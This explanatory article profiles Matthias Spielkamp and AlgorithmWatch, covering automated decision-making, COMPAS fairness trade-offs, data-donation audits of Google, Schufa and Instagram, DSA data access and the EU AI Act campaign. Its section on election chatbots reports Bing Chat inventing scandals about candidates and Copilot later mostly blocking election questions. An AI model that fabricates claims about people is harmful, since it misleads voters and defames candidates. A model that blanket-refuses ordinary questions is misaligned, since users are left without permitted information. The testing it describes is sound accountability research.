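# Matthias Spielkamp and AlgorithmWatch: putting rights first in the regulation of AI

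## Who Matthias Spielkamp is and what he means by automated decision-making

Matthias Spielkamp is a German journalist and the executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich that he co-founded. Its staff investigate software that scores, sorts or makes decisions about people, and they campaign for laws to govern it. Spielkamp has also joined the public debate over two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. Before working on either law, he and his colleagues had chosen to speak of "automated decision-making", or ADM, where most people in the debate say "artificial intelligence". This choice affects which systems they look at and whom they hold responsible.

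### From copyright to algorithms

Spielkamp holds master's degrees in philosophy, from the Free University of Berlin, and in journalism, from the University of Colorado at Boulder. His early subjects were journalism and copyright. In 2004 he co-founded iRights with lawyers and journalists, according to Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation that later gave him a fellowship. Its online magazine, iRights.info, covers legal questions of the digital world and won the Grimme Online Award in 2006. *Matthias Spielkamp*, a profile by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, calls this Germany's most prestigious award for online journalism. In 2011 he co-founded a think tank, iRights.Lab.

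Spielkamp's move to algorithms began with an attempt to fund workshops on how journalists might hold them to account. He told Odenthal (2018), in *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?*, that he had spent four years asking donors for money and that they had no idea what he was talking about. He then applied to the Volkswagen Foundation with Lorenz Matzat, a data journalist, and Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist. The foundation turned down their bid, which included a project on predictive policing. Later, Matzat e-mailed to say that he had reserved the name "Algorithmwatch" as a web domain and on Twitter, and the group decided to publish first and look for funders afterwards.

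In the book chapter *AlgorithmWatch*, Spielkamp (2017) traced the organisation's origins to a paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos on "algorithmic accountability reporting", which prompted a debate among a small international group of journalists in early 2015. Algorithmic accountability is the demand that those who build and use algorithmic systems explain them and answer for their results. AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch on 4 May 2016, with the legal philosopher Lorena Jaume-Palasí as the fourth founder. Spielkamp recalled in a 2025 lecture that the founders worked unpaid at first, according to notes by the media scholar Axel Bruns (Bruns (2025), in *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*). The first grant came a year after the launch.

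AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss organisation, opened its Zurich office in September 2020 with money from the Migros Pioneer Fund, according to staff in AlgorithmWatch's *Let's celebrate* (2021). Spielkamp is president of the Swiss organisation, and Angela Müller, who holds a doctorate in law, directs it. When Matzat left in 2024, Müller also became a shareholder of the Berlin company (AlgorithmWatch, 2024). Spielkamp is the only one of the four founders who still holds a share.

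His other posts, listed on AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page, put him close to the institutions he criticises. He has testified on automation and AI before committees of the Council of Europe, the European Parliament and Germany's Bundestag. From 2020 to 2022 he belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts. The Bundestag elected him to the advisory council to Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that oversees platforms under the Digital Services Act, and he served there from 2024 to 2026. He also sits on the governing boards of the German section of Reporters Without Borders and the consumer-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest.

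### What counts as automated decision-making

The definition dates from the launch. In AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto* the founders, who at that time still read the letters as "algorithmic decision making", described a process in six steps:

1. People design procedures for gathering data.
2. They gather the data.
3. They design algorithms.
4. The algorithms analyse the data.
5. Software interprets the results by a model that people have defined.
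6. Software acts on that interpretation automatically, by a decision model that people have also defined.

Suppose a phone company wants to know which customers will pay their bills. People decide that past debts are relevant, collect records of them, and write a formula that turns the records into a score. People also decide that a score below 650 means "high risk" and that high-risk applicants get no contract. By the time the software refuses an applicant who scored 640, people have made at least four choices that the applicant never sees.

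Five theses accompany the definition. ADM is never neutral. Its creators, who include more than its designer, are responsible for its results. ADM must be intelligible for democracies to control it. Democratic societies have a duty to make it intelligible through technology, regulation and suitable oversight bodies. People must decide how much of their freedom they allow ADM to pre-empt.

Read strictly, the sixth step would exclude many of the systems that worry Spielkamp most. A credit score often leads to no automatic action, because a bank employee looks at it and then decides about the loan. He told Odenthal that such decisions are not always fully automatic but that the score has great influence on them, and he counts them as ADM. The founders had already included such cases in AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement*, which covers processes that predict or prescribe human action as well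 as those that decide by themselves. In the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, by contrast, software checks claims for social benefits against the tax agency's database and then issues the decision itself, according to the programme of the Berlin conference re:publica. ADM covers both cases, whereas a law confined to full automation would cover only Trelleborg, and an organisation could escape it by having an employee approve each result.

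The fullest account of "automated decision-making" is in the introduction to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2019* (2019), which Spielkamp signed with the journalist Brigitte Alfter and Ralph Müller-Eiselt of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They objected to the term "artificial intelligence" for three reasons. It is too vague to be useful, since it covers a wide range of disputed ideas. The word "intelligence" suggests that machines have intentions of their own. And much of the software that nobody would call intelligent, such as a simple rule-based risk score, can still badly damage someone's life.

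The drawback of the broader term is that almost anything can fall under it. Spielkamp conceded to Odenthal that a Roman aqueduct was arguably a form of automation. Contributors to the 2019 report spent much of their discussion on whether particular examples belonged in it, and when in doubt they usually included them. The second test, which really defines the field, is whether a system affects justice, equality, participation or public welfare. That is a political judgement, and reasonable people can apply it differently. But "artificial intelligence" is also vague, and a debate organised around that term can leave out a crude spreadsheet that cuts off someone's benefits.

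### Why the user has to answer too

The three signatories use "system" to mean the decision-making model, the code, the data and the whole political and economic setting, including the decision to use automation in the first place. Their example is SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud. Besides asking whether its data was biased, as an engineer might, Spielkamp and his co-signatories ask whether using the data was legal and why the government wanted the system at all. They ask, for instance, whether budget cuts had left too few case workers, or whether ministers wanted to push poor people into badly paid jobs. Those are questions for the ministry, because a software company cannot answer them, so the concept of ADM brings the buyer and operator under scrutiny along with the maker.

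Spielkamp holds developers responsible for discrimination by their systems. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch*, he gave the example of skin-cancer software that performs much worse for people of colour. He argued that critics who discover the gap do not have to explain it, because building a system that does not discriminate is the developer's job. He also warned that fixing such faults is not enough. If engineers repair a face recognition system that fails more often on dark skin, the police may simply end up with a more effective means of surveillance, without anyone having asked whether the system should be used at all.

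The weakness of this way of assigning responsibility is that if the designer, the buyer, the ministry and perhaps the parliament all "create" a system, each can blame the others when it goes wrong. The manifesto establishes that responsibility is shared but leaves open how to divide it, which is a matter for legislators and courts.

### COMPAS and the choice between kinds of fairness

Spielkamp applied the idea to an American controversy in *Inspecting Algorithms for Bias* (June 2017), an essay for MIT Technology Review. Judges in the United States were consulting COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when they set bail or passed sentence. The news organisation ProPublica had compared the program's scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in one Florida county with whether they reoffended. COMPAS was right about equally often for black and white defendants,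 but its errors differed. Black defendants were almost twice as likely to be labelled high-risk and then not reoffend, while white defendants were more often labelled low-risk and then did reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and three criminal-justice researchers disputed the findings.

Spielkamp put the dispute to Krishna Gummadi, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, who said both sides were right. ProPublica had compared error rates, while Northpointe had compared precision (also known as positive predictive value), which is the share of people flagged as dangerous by the program who do reoffend. Invented numbers show how the two measures can give different results.

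| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 750 (5.3%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 of 500 (20%) | 90 of 250 (36%) |

A judge can trust a flag equally in both groups, and in that sense the tool is fair. But someone who will never reoffend has a one in five chance of being wrongly flagged in group A, compared with about one in nineteen in group B. The tool also misses reoffenders far more often in group B.

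Better programming does not remove the conflict as long as the predictions are imperfect. The share of non-reoffenders who get a wrongful flag is the product of three quantities:

(reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × (share of reoffenders caught)

For group A that is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is one third × 0.25 × 0.64, or 5.3%. The middle number is the same for both groups because precision is equal, and the developer cannot change the first, which is a fact about the groups. To equalise the wrongful flags, the tool would have to catch three times as large a share of reoffenders in group B as in group A, which would be a new inequality. Or the developer could let it wrongly flag 150 people in group B, raising the rate there to 20% as well. Then only 160 of the 310 flags in group B would be correct, so a flag would be right 52% of the time in group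 B and 80% of the time in group A.

Spielkamp concluded that lawmakers, courts and an informed public, rather than the companies that write the software, should decide which errors matter most. The arithmetic proves only that somebody has to choose. His view that the choice belongs to the public is a further claim about democracy, and it depends on what is at stake, which here is people's liberty. The essay does not explain how a legislature would set such a standard or who would be responsible if a program failed to meet it.

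Spielkamp wrote that AlgorithmWatch differed from many critics of ADM because it feared that the technology "could be demonized undeservedly". He argued that human decisions are often worse than people assume, citing a study in which parole boards freed more prisoners just after a meal break. He also cited the New York police's stop-and-frisk searches. Officers stopped people 4.4 million times between January 2004 and June 2012; 88% of the stops led to nothing further, and about 83% of those stopped were black or Hispanic. He thought that ADM, used well, could make such decisions fairer. The New York figures show that analysing data can expose human bias, but not that ADM would reduce it. A program trained on the records of those stops might well have reproduced the bias.

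### The Automating Society reports

American cases of this kind dominated the European debate, and the 2019 report was an attempt to find out what was in use in Europe. Spielkamp edited it, Alfter coordinated the researchers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Open Society Foundations supported it. It covered twelve EU member states and the EU institutions, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung's project reframe[Tech] counted more than 60 case studies in it. Each contributor had about five days, which was too little time for freedom of information requests or for pursuing an agency that refused to answer. AlgorithmWatch presented the report in the European Parliament on 29 January 2019.

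The larger second edition covered sixteen countries, and more than 40 people worked on it, including over 30 researchers and journalists, its project manager Fabio Chiusi told a conference of investigative reporters in *Automating Society 2020* (Chiusi, 2020). Spielkamp was one of four editors, but Chiusi wrote the introduction, so its sharper tone should not be attributed to Spielkamp.

The country chapters combine reported stories with catalogues of cases, a mixture typical of AlgorithmWatch's work. In his 2025 lecture, as Bruns summarised it, Spielkamp described a gap between academic research, which is slow, and newspapers, which have less and less money for long investigations. AlgorithmWatch was meant to fill it with the tools of data journalism, then use the findings to argue for policy changes. Its reporters still publish investigations of systems in use. It has also gathered evidence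 from the public, for instance by asking people to share their credit records for the OpenSCHUFA project.

The best-known case in the 2020 edition comes from Britain, where the pandemic had forced schools to cancel final exams and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to assign grades. Chiusi (2020) recounts in *Life in the automated society* that Ofqual wanted the spread of grades to resemble that of earlier years, because it expected teachers' estimates to be too generous. Thousands of students got lower grades than they had expected. They protested in London, and the government dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' grades. This was another form of the problem Spielkamp had described in COMPAS, because Ofqual chose fairness between one year's students and the next, and that choice harmed individual students.

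In February 2020 judges in The Hague found that SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and its use ended. Chiusi also reported successes. In Spain a system called VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, had helped to protect many women, and in Portugal an automated check on medical prescriptions had reportedly cut fraud by 80% in a year.

AlgorithmWatch's press release *Vast increase of Automated Decision-Making and AI-Based Systems in Europe* (2020) drew on more than 100 examples to claim that the "vast majority" of uses put people at risk rather than help them. The examples cannot support that claim about Europe as a whole, because nobody knew how many systems existed and the researchers did not draw a random sample. A system that provokes a protest or a lawsuit is also far easier to find than one that pays out the right benefit. The claim of a "vast increase"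 since 2019 is weak too, because the second edition covered four more countries, so some growth in the number of cases was to be expected even if nothing else had changed. The shortage of good examples did not come from a refusal to look for them, since the plan on the project page of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report* was for the second edition to highlight the opportunities of ADM where possible. Chiusi himself wrote that a true judgement would need more data on how the systems work. The reports do establish that such systems were in use across many countries and policy fields, often with little public debate beforehand.

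AlgorithmWatch's recommendations became more demanding from one edition of *Automating Society* to the next. In the first, published in 2019, the organisation asked mainly for training for citizens and civil servants, oversight bodies with enough expertise, and a place for civil liberties groups in the discussion. It urged politicians to focus on current developments and called talk of "super-intelligence" a distraction. It also warned against relying on data protection law alone. Predictive policing can send ever more patrols into a neighbourhood without using anyone's personal data, in which case the EU's data protection regulation does not apply.

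AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) called for binding rules. Under its proposals, EU law would oblige member states to keep public registers of the ADM systems their authorities use, stating each system's purpose, logic and developer. Researchers, journalists and civil society groups would have a legal right to data, and face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance would be banned until further notice. The report also called for each country to have an independent centre of expertise, with no regulatory powers, to advise government and industry.

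The organisation also called for audits but acknowledged that little was known about how to carry them out. It listed nine sets of open questions, including what information an auditor needs and who audits the auditors. Loi and Spielkamp found the same problem when they compared 16 sets of guidelines for the public sector in *Towards accountability in the use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*. Some of the guidelines described procedures that amounted to auditing, but the debate had still not made clear what entitles an auditor to inspect a system or what the inspection is meant to achieve.

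## Testing algorithms from outside, and the right to the data

AlgorithmWatch began testing systems well before anyone settled those questions about auditors. It uses outside audits, in which people without access to a system's code study its output. Since 2017 its staff and partners have tested Google's search results, Germany's best-known credit score, Instagram's feed and several chatbots. Some findings are much stronger than others. The obstacles to this testing became Spielkamp's main argument for a legal right to data.

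### How to test a system without its code

The phone company described earlier refuses customers who score below 650. A researcher who suspects that it marks down young people could send in pairs of invented applications that differ only in age. If the younger applicant scores lower every time, age is the cause. Automated test queries are good at identifying causes because the tester controls what goes in. A researcher can learn little from them about how often real customers are harmed, since the invented applicants may not resemble those customers. A researcher at HIIG saw the same difficulty with search engines, where an automated query lacks a real user's browsing history.

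In data donation, customers give researchers their scores. This shows how the software scored real people, but only those who chose to take part. If young donors have worse scores, the reason may be their age or their short credit histories, and the donated records may not be enough to separate the two.

Reports from people affected can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. AlgorithmWatch gathered reports of discrimination through a project called Unding. A more recent example is Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency, which changed its scoring method on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). The consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. Some people's scores had fallen sharply although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. The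 cases show that this happens but not how often, because people who are content with their score rarely visit an advice centre.

### Google before the 2017 election

AlgorithmWatch's first large test was about the "filter bubble". The American activist Eli Pariser had argued that personalised software shows people mostly what fits their existing views, so citizens end up with different facts. Before the Bundestag election of 24 September 2017, volunteers installed a browser plug-in called Datenspende, German for "data donation". Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine politicians and sent the first page of results to a server. The queries were identical, but they ran in the volunteers' own browsers, with their own histories and Google accounts. Six state media authorities paid for the project, and Katharina Zweig's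 group in Kaiserslautern analysed the data.

Published figures for the number of participants differ. The English version of the final report, *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), reports 4,384 installations. After cleaning, the data included Google results from 1,705 users and Google News results from 1,550. Part of the loss came from an early Firefox version that gave all its users the same identification number. A later journal article, *What did you see?* (2019), gives the figure as "more than 4000 people", which is close to the number of installations.

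People who searched for the same politician at the same time got nearly the same page. On average only one or two of about nine ordinary results differed, according to the German original, *Wer sieht was?* (2018). For parties, three or four differed, but only one or two once the team allowed for regional results such as the pages of local branches. An outsider cannot tell whether two lists differ because of place, language or personal profile. But personalisation can account for no more than the total difference, which was small. A few users did get very different lists, probably because they had set Google to another language.

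The donors were not a representative sample, but Krafft and colleagues expected that a broader group would change the results little, since even English-language users in several countries received similar lists. According to Bruns, Spielkamp later named a more serious limit, which was that the search terms were very generic. Someone who types a loaded question about immigration might get a more personal selection than someone who types "Angela Merkel", and the study did not test such questions. Comparing users also could not reveal a slant that Google applied to everybody. AlgorithmWatch published the study even though, within these limits, it largely cleared Google of the charge.

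### OpenSCHUFA

In early 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany set out to reconstruct Schufa's secret formula. Lorenz Matzat led the project, and AlgorithmWatch (2019) lists Spielkamp among the five people behind its concept and realisation. Volunteers requested their credit records, photographed the main table and uploaded it. The form described in AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* also invited them to give their age, gender, country of birth, income and missed payments, so that analysts could look for discrimination. More than 1,800 supporters gave nearly €44,000 to fund the work.

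About nine in ten of the requested records never arrived. In October 2018 Spielkamp told Odenthal that there had been more than 27,000 requests and about 2,900 uploads. He said many donors came from the organisers' own "bubble" and were well-off people without a bad score. By late November the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) had counted more than 30,000 requests to Schufa and 3,000 donations.

Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of the records, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. Some people had poor scores although Schufa held no negative information about them. In one case two versions of the score differed by up to 10 per cent, and Schufa's clients apparently still used the older version. The Open Knowledge Foundation added that young men often scored worse, and that Schufa had at most three pieces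 of information about almost a quarter of the donors.

The difference between versions is the firmest of these findings, because it doesn't depend on a representative sample. A score is a forecast, and someone who has never missed a payment may still resemble people who later do, so the Open Knowledge Foundation was wrong to conclude that the procedure is "broken" if people without debts or defaults get bad scores. To test the forecasts, the analysts would have needed to know who later defaulted, as ProPublica knew which defendants in Florida had reoffended.

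The project did not achieve its main aim. In November 2018 its organisers were still trying to decipher parts of the formula. They had planned to correct the skewed sample by appealing to particular groups, but after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, Schufa sent people much less information, and the organisers could not use the new records.

### Instagram and the dispute with Facebook

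AlgorithmWatch launched a browser add-on in March 2020 to study how Instagram ranks posts. Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail* reported the first investigation. For this study, 26 volunteers followed a selection of 37 people who use Instagram for their business, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion or beauty. The add-on recorded which of their posts appeared at the top of the volunteers' feeds. Image-recognition software found women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 21% of the business users' posts, but such posts made up 30% of what the volunteers saw. The two shares should have been about equal if Instagram's selection had been neutral.

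The method paper in *Undress or fail* (Schacht, 2020) is more cautious. Around a third of the volunteers with enough data to analyse separately did not show the pattern, and a large share of the data came from very few people. The differences passed a standard significance test, but that test treats every sighting of a post as independent. The 2,924 sightings came from 26 people, who saw some posts repeatedly, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

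Facebook, which owns Instagram, called the research flawed and said it ranks posts by the content and accounts a user has shown an interest in, not by "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". Both sides could be right, because if many users linger on bikini pictures, software that ranks posts by attention will favour them without any rule about clothing. Kayser-Bril pointed to a 2015 Facebook patent that lists "state of undress" among the things a ranking could use, but the patent does not prove that Instagram does so. A nutrition coach whose followers see only her swimsuit pictures has the same problem either way, but a regulator who wants to order a remedy needs to know the cause.

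The panel grew to about 1,500 volunteers. According to AlgorithmWatch, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung used their data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' timelines. In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting. By AlgorithmWatch's account, the company objected that its terms of service forbid automated data collection, and spoke of moving to "more formal engagement" if the matter stayed unresolved. It also alleged a breach of the GDPR, because the feeds contained pictures by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch took this as a veiled threat. On 13 July it decided to end the project and delete its data, saying it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars.

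In Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*, Facebook says it had privacy concerns and contacted AlgorithmWatch several times so that the research could continue within its terms. "We did not threaten to sue them," it said. The phrase "more formal engagement" is vague enough to fit both accounts. AlgorithmWatch answered the privacy concerns by saying that its server deleted other people's data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in the published code. This was a real safeguard, but the add-on still sent the data to the server, so Facebook's concern had some basis. Because the project ended, no court decided the question. AlgorithmWatch went on to use data donation in DataSkop, which studied YouTube's recommendations with funding from Germany's research ministry.

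### Asking chatbots about elections

AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots with automated queries. With AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, it questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot) about the October 2023 elections in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse. Academics and journalists helped write the questions. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) lists 3,515 prompts, but the team could run only 867 because Microsoft's defences against automated visitors kept interrupting the work. Many prompts ran more than once, which produced 5,759 answers. Thirteen people then classified 1,374 of them.

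| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

Among other errors, the chatbot gave wrong election dates, invented scandals and named a lead candidate in Hesse who had retired more than a year earlier. It was also inconsistent. When asked thirteen times in German who was standing in Hesse, it answered correctly only about one time in five, although the right information was available from the start.

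The 31% is a share of test answers, not of the answers voters saw. The testers chose the questions, and some were leading, such as one asking why a named politician faced allegations of corruption. The comparison between languages is also rough, because the French questions concerned only Switzerland. These limits do not affect the finding that identical questions got contradictory answers.

The testers informed Microsoft, which said it had corrected some answers. In a small retest, the poll figures were better and the chatbot no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels, but in two of three trials it still made up a scandal about a candidate. For the 2024 elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg, AlgorithmWatch tested Copilot, Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models. It reported problems to the companies after the first two elections and used the third, three weeks later, to look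 for changes. According to Bruns, Copilot changed mostly by blocking questions about the elections. Marsh judged in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* that chatbots had improved in some respects but remained unsuitable as a source on politics.

Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, on the German federal election of 2025, again found inaccurate answers. The 2023 error rates are for a product built on GPT-4 and do not show how accurate the chatbots of late 2026 are. A wrong answer also does not prove that an election was harmed. In *10 Questions about AI and elections*, AlgorithmWatch's own staff, Helming and Marsh (2024), saw very little evidence that manipulated content had changed any outcome. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that people had overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections.

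### Why Spielkamp wants a legal right to data

In his 2025 lecture, as Bruns summarised it, Spielkamp argued that data donation would be unnecessary if the law secured better access to data. His reasons come from the projects. Volunteers are few and differ from the population. A platform can stop a study by invoking its own terms of service, which it can rewrite. Data that a company offers voluntarily can also disappear, so access cannot depend on the platform's consent. AlgorithmWatch recalls that almost half the British advertisements in Facebook's public archive vanished days before the general election of December 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* criticises the company for cutting back a tool that outsiders used to study the platform.

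The argument is convincing about consent, but researchers still have to trust the platform. Even under a legal duty to share data, the platform extracts it from its own systems, and researchers may not notice if something is missing. Donated data provides an independent check. Spielkamp also wants donations to continue, though his reason is that he expects access under the Digital Services Act to remain limited even in the best conditions. He would also have liked to turn the Google project into a permanent, representative panel of users.

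AlgorithmWatch lobbied for access rights while the EU was drafting the Act, and more than 6,000 people signed its open letter after the Instagram dispute. Spielkamp says this work had some influence on the law, which is plausible but hard to measure.

### What researchers can ask for under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Research under the article must concern "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public debate. The requirements for researchers depend on the data they want.

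Researchers apply to the company itself for data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. They do not need a university post and can work for a non-profit organisation. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what their research requires.

Internal data, for example on how a feed ranks posts, requires a longer procedure:

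1. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, either in the country where the platform has its EU base (often Ireland) or at home. A coordinator at home makes a first assessment and passes it on.
2. The coordinator in the platform's country checks the conditions above and two more. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research, and must promise to publish the results free of charge.
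3. If the applicant qualifies, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
5. The coordinator decides on that proposal within another 15 days.

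This procedure has been open since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect, and researchers apply through an online portal. AlgorithmWatch had tried out Article 40 earlier and met considerable bureaucratic hurdles, as Bruns noted that September, so its experience is little guide to how the newer procedure works in 2026. The Commission has enforced the rules on public data, fining the platform X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. But a team studying an election campaign cannot wait for an authority to examine its application and then settle a dispute with the platform, so it may still need volunteers or automated queries.

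### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection is stronger against a legal right to data than against data donation, because donors agree to take part, while users whose data a platform passes to researchers may never hear of it. Article 40 replaces the user's consent with checks on the researcher's purpose, need and security. AlgorithmWatch had also proposed an intermediary institution to manage access for research in the public interest. Such safeguards reduce the risk of a leak or misuse but do not remove it, and whether the remaining risk is justified depends on what the research can reveal.

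Spielkamp takes a fairly moderate view of trade secrets. He told Odenthal that he had never quite made up his mind about intellectual property, and that society had chosen to protect such secrets by law. His concern is whether the whole public may see them or only a body with the right to inspect them. Article 40 provides the narrower kind of access. Vetted researchers can study confidential data that competitors never see, and a platform that objects on grounds of secrecy has to offer an alternative.

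None of this applies to Schufa, which is not an online platform. People can ask how a credit agency reached their own score, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified that right in an Austrian case. As Blasek (2025) summarises the ruling, the agency need not disclose its algorithm, but it must explain which personal data it used and how, and trade secrets do not justify refusing all information. An explanation of one person's score cannot show whether young men as a group do worse, so somebody still has to collect many people's records. The Austrian privacy group noyb has gathered more than 28,000 scores from another agency, CRIF. Its *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* announced a plan to compare them with the people's actual finances, which OpenSCHUFA never managed to do.

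## Rights before risk classes: his case on the EU AI Act

The Austrian credit case concerned what one person could demand from one company. A law built around such claims is rights-based. A risk-based law sorts systems by what people use them for and sets duties for each category that apply whether or not anybody complains. The AI Act is mostly risk-based. It bans a few uses and sets strict duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, but few for most other software.

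AlgorithmWatch wanted the Act to require checks before a system goes into use and to let the people it affects bring claims. Under a purely risk-based law, a person harmed by a system depends on an authority to act. A purely rights-based law lets them act without one, but they first have to find out that software played a part, and then need time and money for a dispute.

### Why voluntary principles were not enough

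In 2019 AlgorithmWatch began collecting ethics guidelines for automated decision-making from companies, governments and civil society. A year later it had more than 160. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of them. Most of the rest were voluntary commitments or general recommendations in vague language. Haas and Gießler wrote that even the guidelines of IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers, had little effect because companies such as Facebook and Google did not apply them, although many of their engineers belong to IEEE. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists 167 documents and has accepted no new ones since April 2024 for lack of money.

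The count covers only what the documents provide for, and a company may keep a promise that nobody can enforce. But someone who loses a job or a loan cannot hold the company to it. Spielkamp took the same position on the largest AI models. In AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal*, a press release on the December 2023 political agreement, he welcomed the fact that these models were "not merely left to self-regulation".

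AlgorithmWatch has written its own voluntary guidance, including an assessment tool for public authorities that consists of two practical checklists. appliedAI, a German AI initiative, includes the tool in its overview of ethics tools. A city can use the checklists without waiting for a law, but its residents cannot require it to do so.

### What the campaign asked for and what it got

For the final negotiations in 2023, AlgorithmWatch and twelve other organisations drafted a list of demands that 150 groups in all supported. AlgorithmWatch's *Final EU negotiations* sets out the demands, and its *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) gives the coalition's verdict on the results. In the Act, a "provider" develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses it.

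| Demand | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Ban all remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places | Bans live use by police, with exceptions; allows searches of recorded footage |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it in workplaces and education, but not for police or migration authorities |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment by every deployer of a high-risk system | Required of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some banks and insurers |
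| Public register of high-risk uses | Public authorities must register their use; private deployers need not; police and migration entries stay secret |
| Rights to information, complaint and redress | Rights to an explanation and to complain to an authority |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Exempts systems used exclusively for national security, defence or the military |
| A fixed list of high-risk uses | Lets providers declare that a listed system is not high-risk |
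| Disclosure of AI's energy use | Providers of general-purpose AI models must document it |

AlgorithmWatch counted the impact assessment and the duties of deployers among its successes, and credited civil society advocacy for them. But the assessment is weaker than the campaign wanted. Deployers must list the risks to people and say how they will respond if harm occurs. According to the coalition, nothing explicitly obliges them to judge whether a risk is acceptable or to prevent it, and they need not consult the people affected. A welfare office could record that its software may wrongly accuse poor families of fraud and still use it. Other law would still bind the office, as it bound the Dutch government over SyRI, but someone would have to sue to enforce it.

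The fiercest dispute was over biometric surveillance. As the talks wore on, Angela Müller protested in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act drama* that member states were pressing Parliament to accept systems it had wanted to ban, including software that identifies protesters from recordings. The coalition held that every use of face recognition in public spaces violates people's rights. A full ban would also stop police from looking for a terror suspect in a crowd, so the demand only makes sense if the threat to everyone's anonymity outweighs the benefit of such searches. For searches of recorded footage, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires police to get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, with some exceptions, and to document each use. The coalition considered such safeguards easy to get around and warned that suspicion of any crime could be enough to justify a search.

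The coalition accepted that national security can warrant exceptions but wanted authorities to justify each one. It feared that a government could invoke national security to introduce mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. It also blamed the EU for setting a precedent for the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, also contains a broad national security exemption.

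### Who decides what is high-risk

In the Commission's first draft, any system intended for a use on the high-risk list was high-risk. The member states and Parliament each added a filter to exclude some of these systems. More than a hundred organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, objected in Access Now's *Joint statement* that companies could then decide whether the law applied to them. They predicted legal uncertainty, overstretched authorities and an advantage for unscrupulous developers. The campaigners were defending a risk class here because most of the rights they wanted depended on the list, so a clear list protected people better than a flexible one.

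The final Act kept the filter but limited it. A provider can use it if, for example, its system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning, register the system and show the assessment to an authority on request. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The provider makes the first decision, as the campaigners feared, but an authority can overrule it. How much this protects people depends on whether authorities have the staff to check.

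### General-purpose AI and the question of who answers for it

A list of uses is a poor fit for a model that can draft a letter, diagnose a rash or rank job applicants. In spring 2023 AlgorithmWatch backed five demands by a group of experts that included the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation:

1. The law should define general-purpose AI broadly and not cover only chatbots.
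2. It should recognise that the models carry risks of their own, which the companies building products on them cannot fully remove.
3. It should cover the whole product cycle, including the developer's choice of data and design.
4. Developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.
5. Regulators should avoid narrow tests that turn into a box-ticking exercise, and should consult widely, including outside industry.

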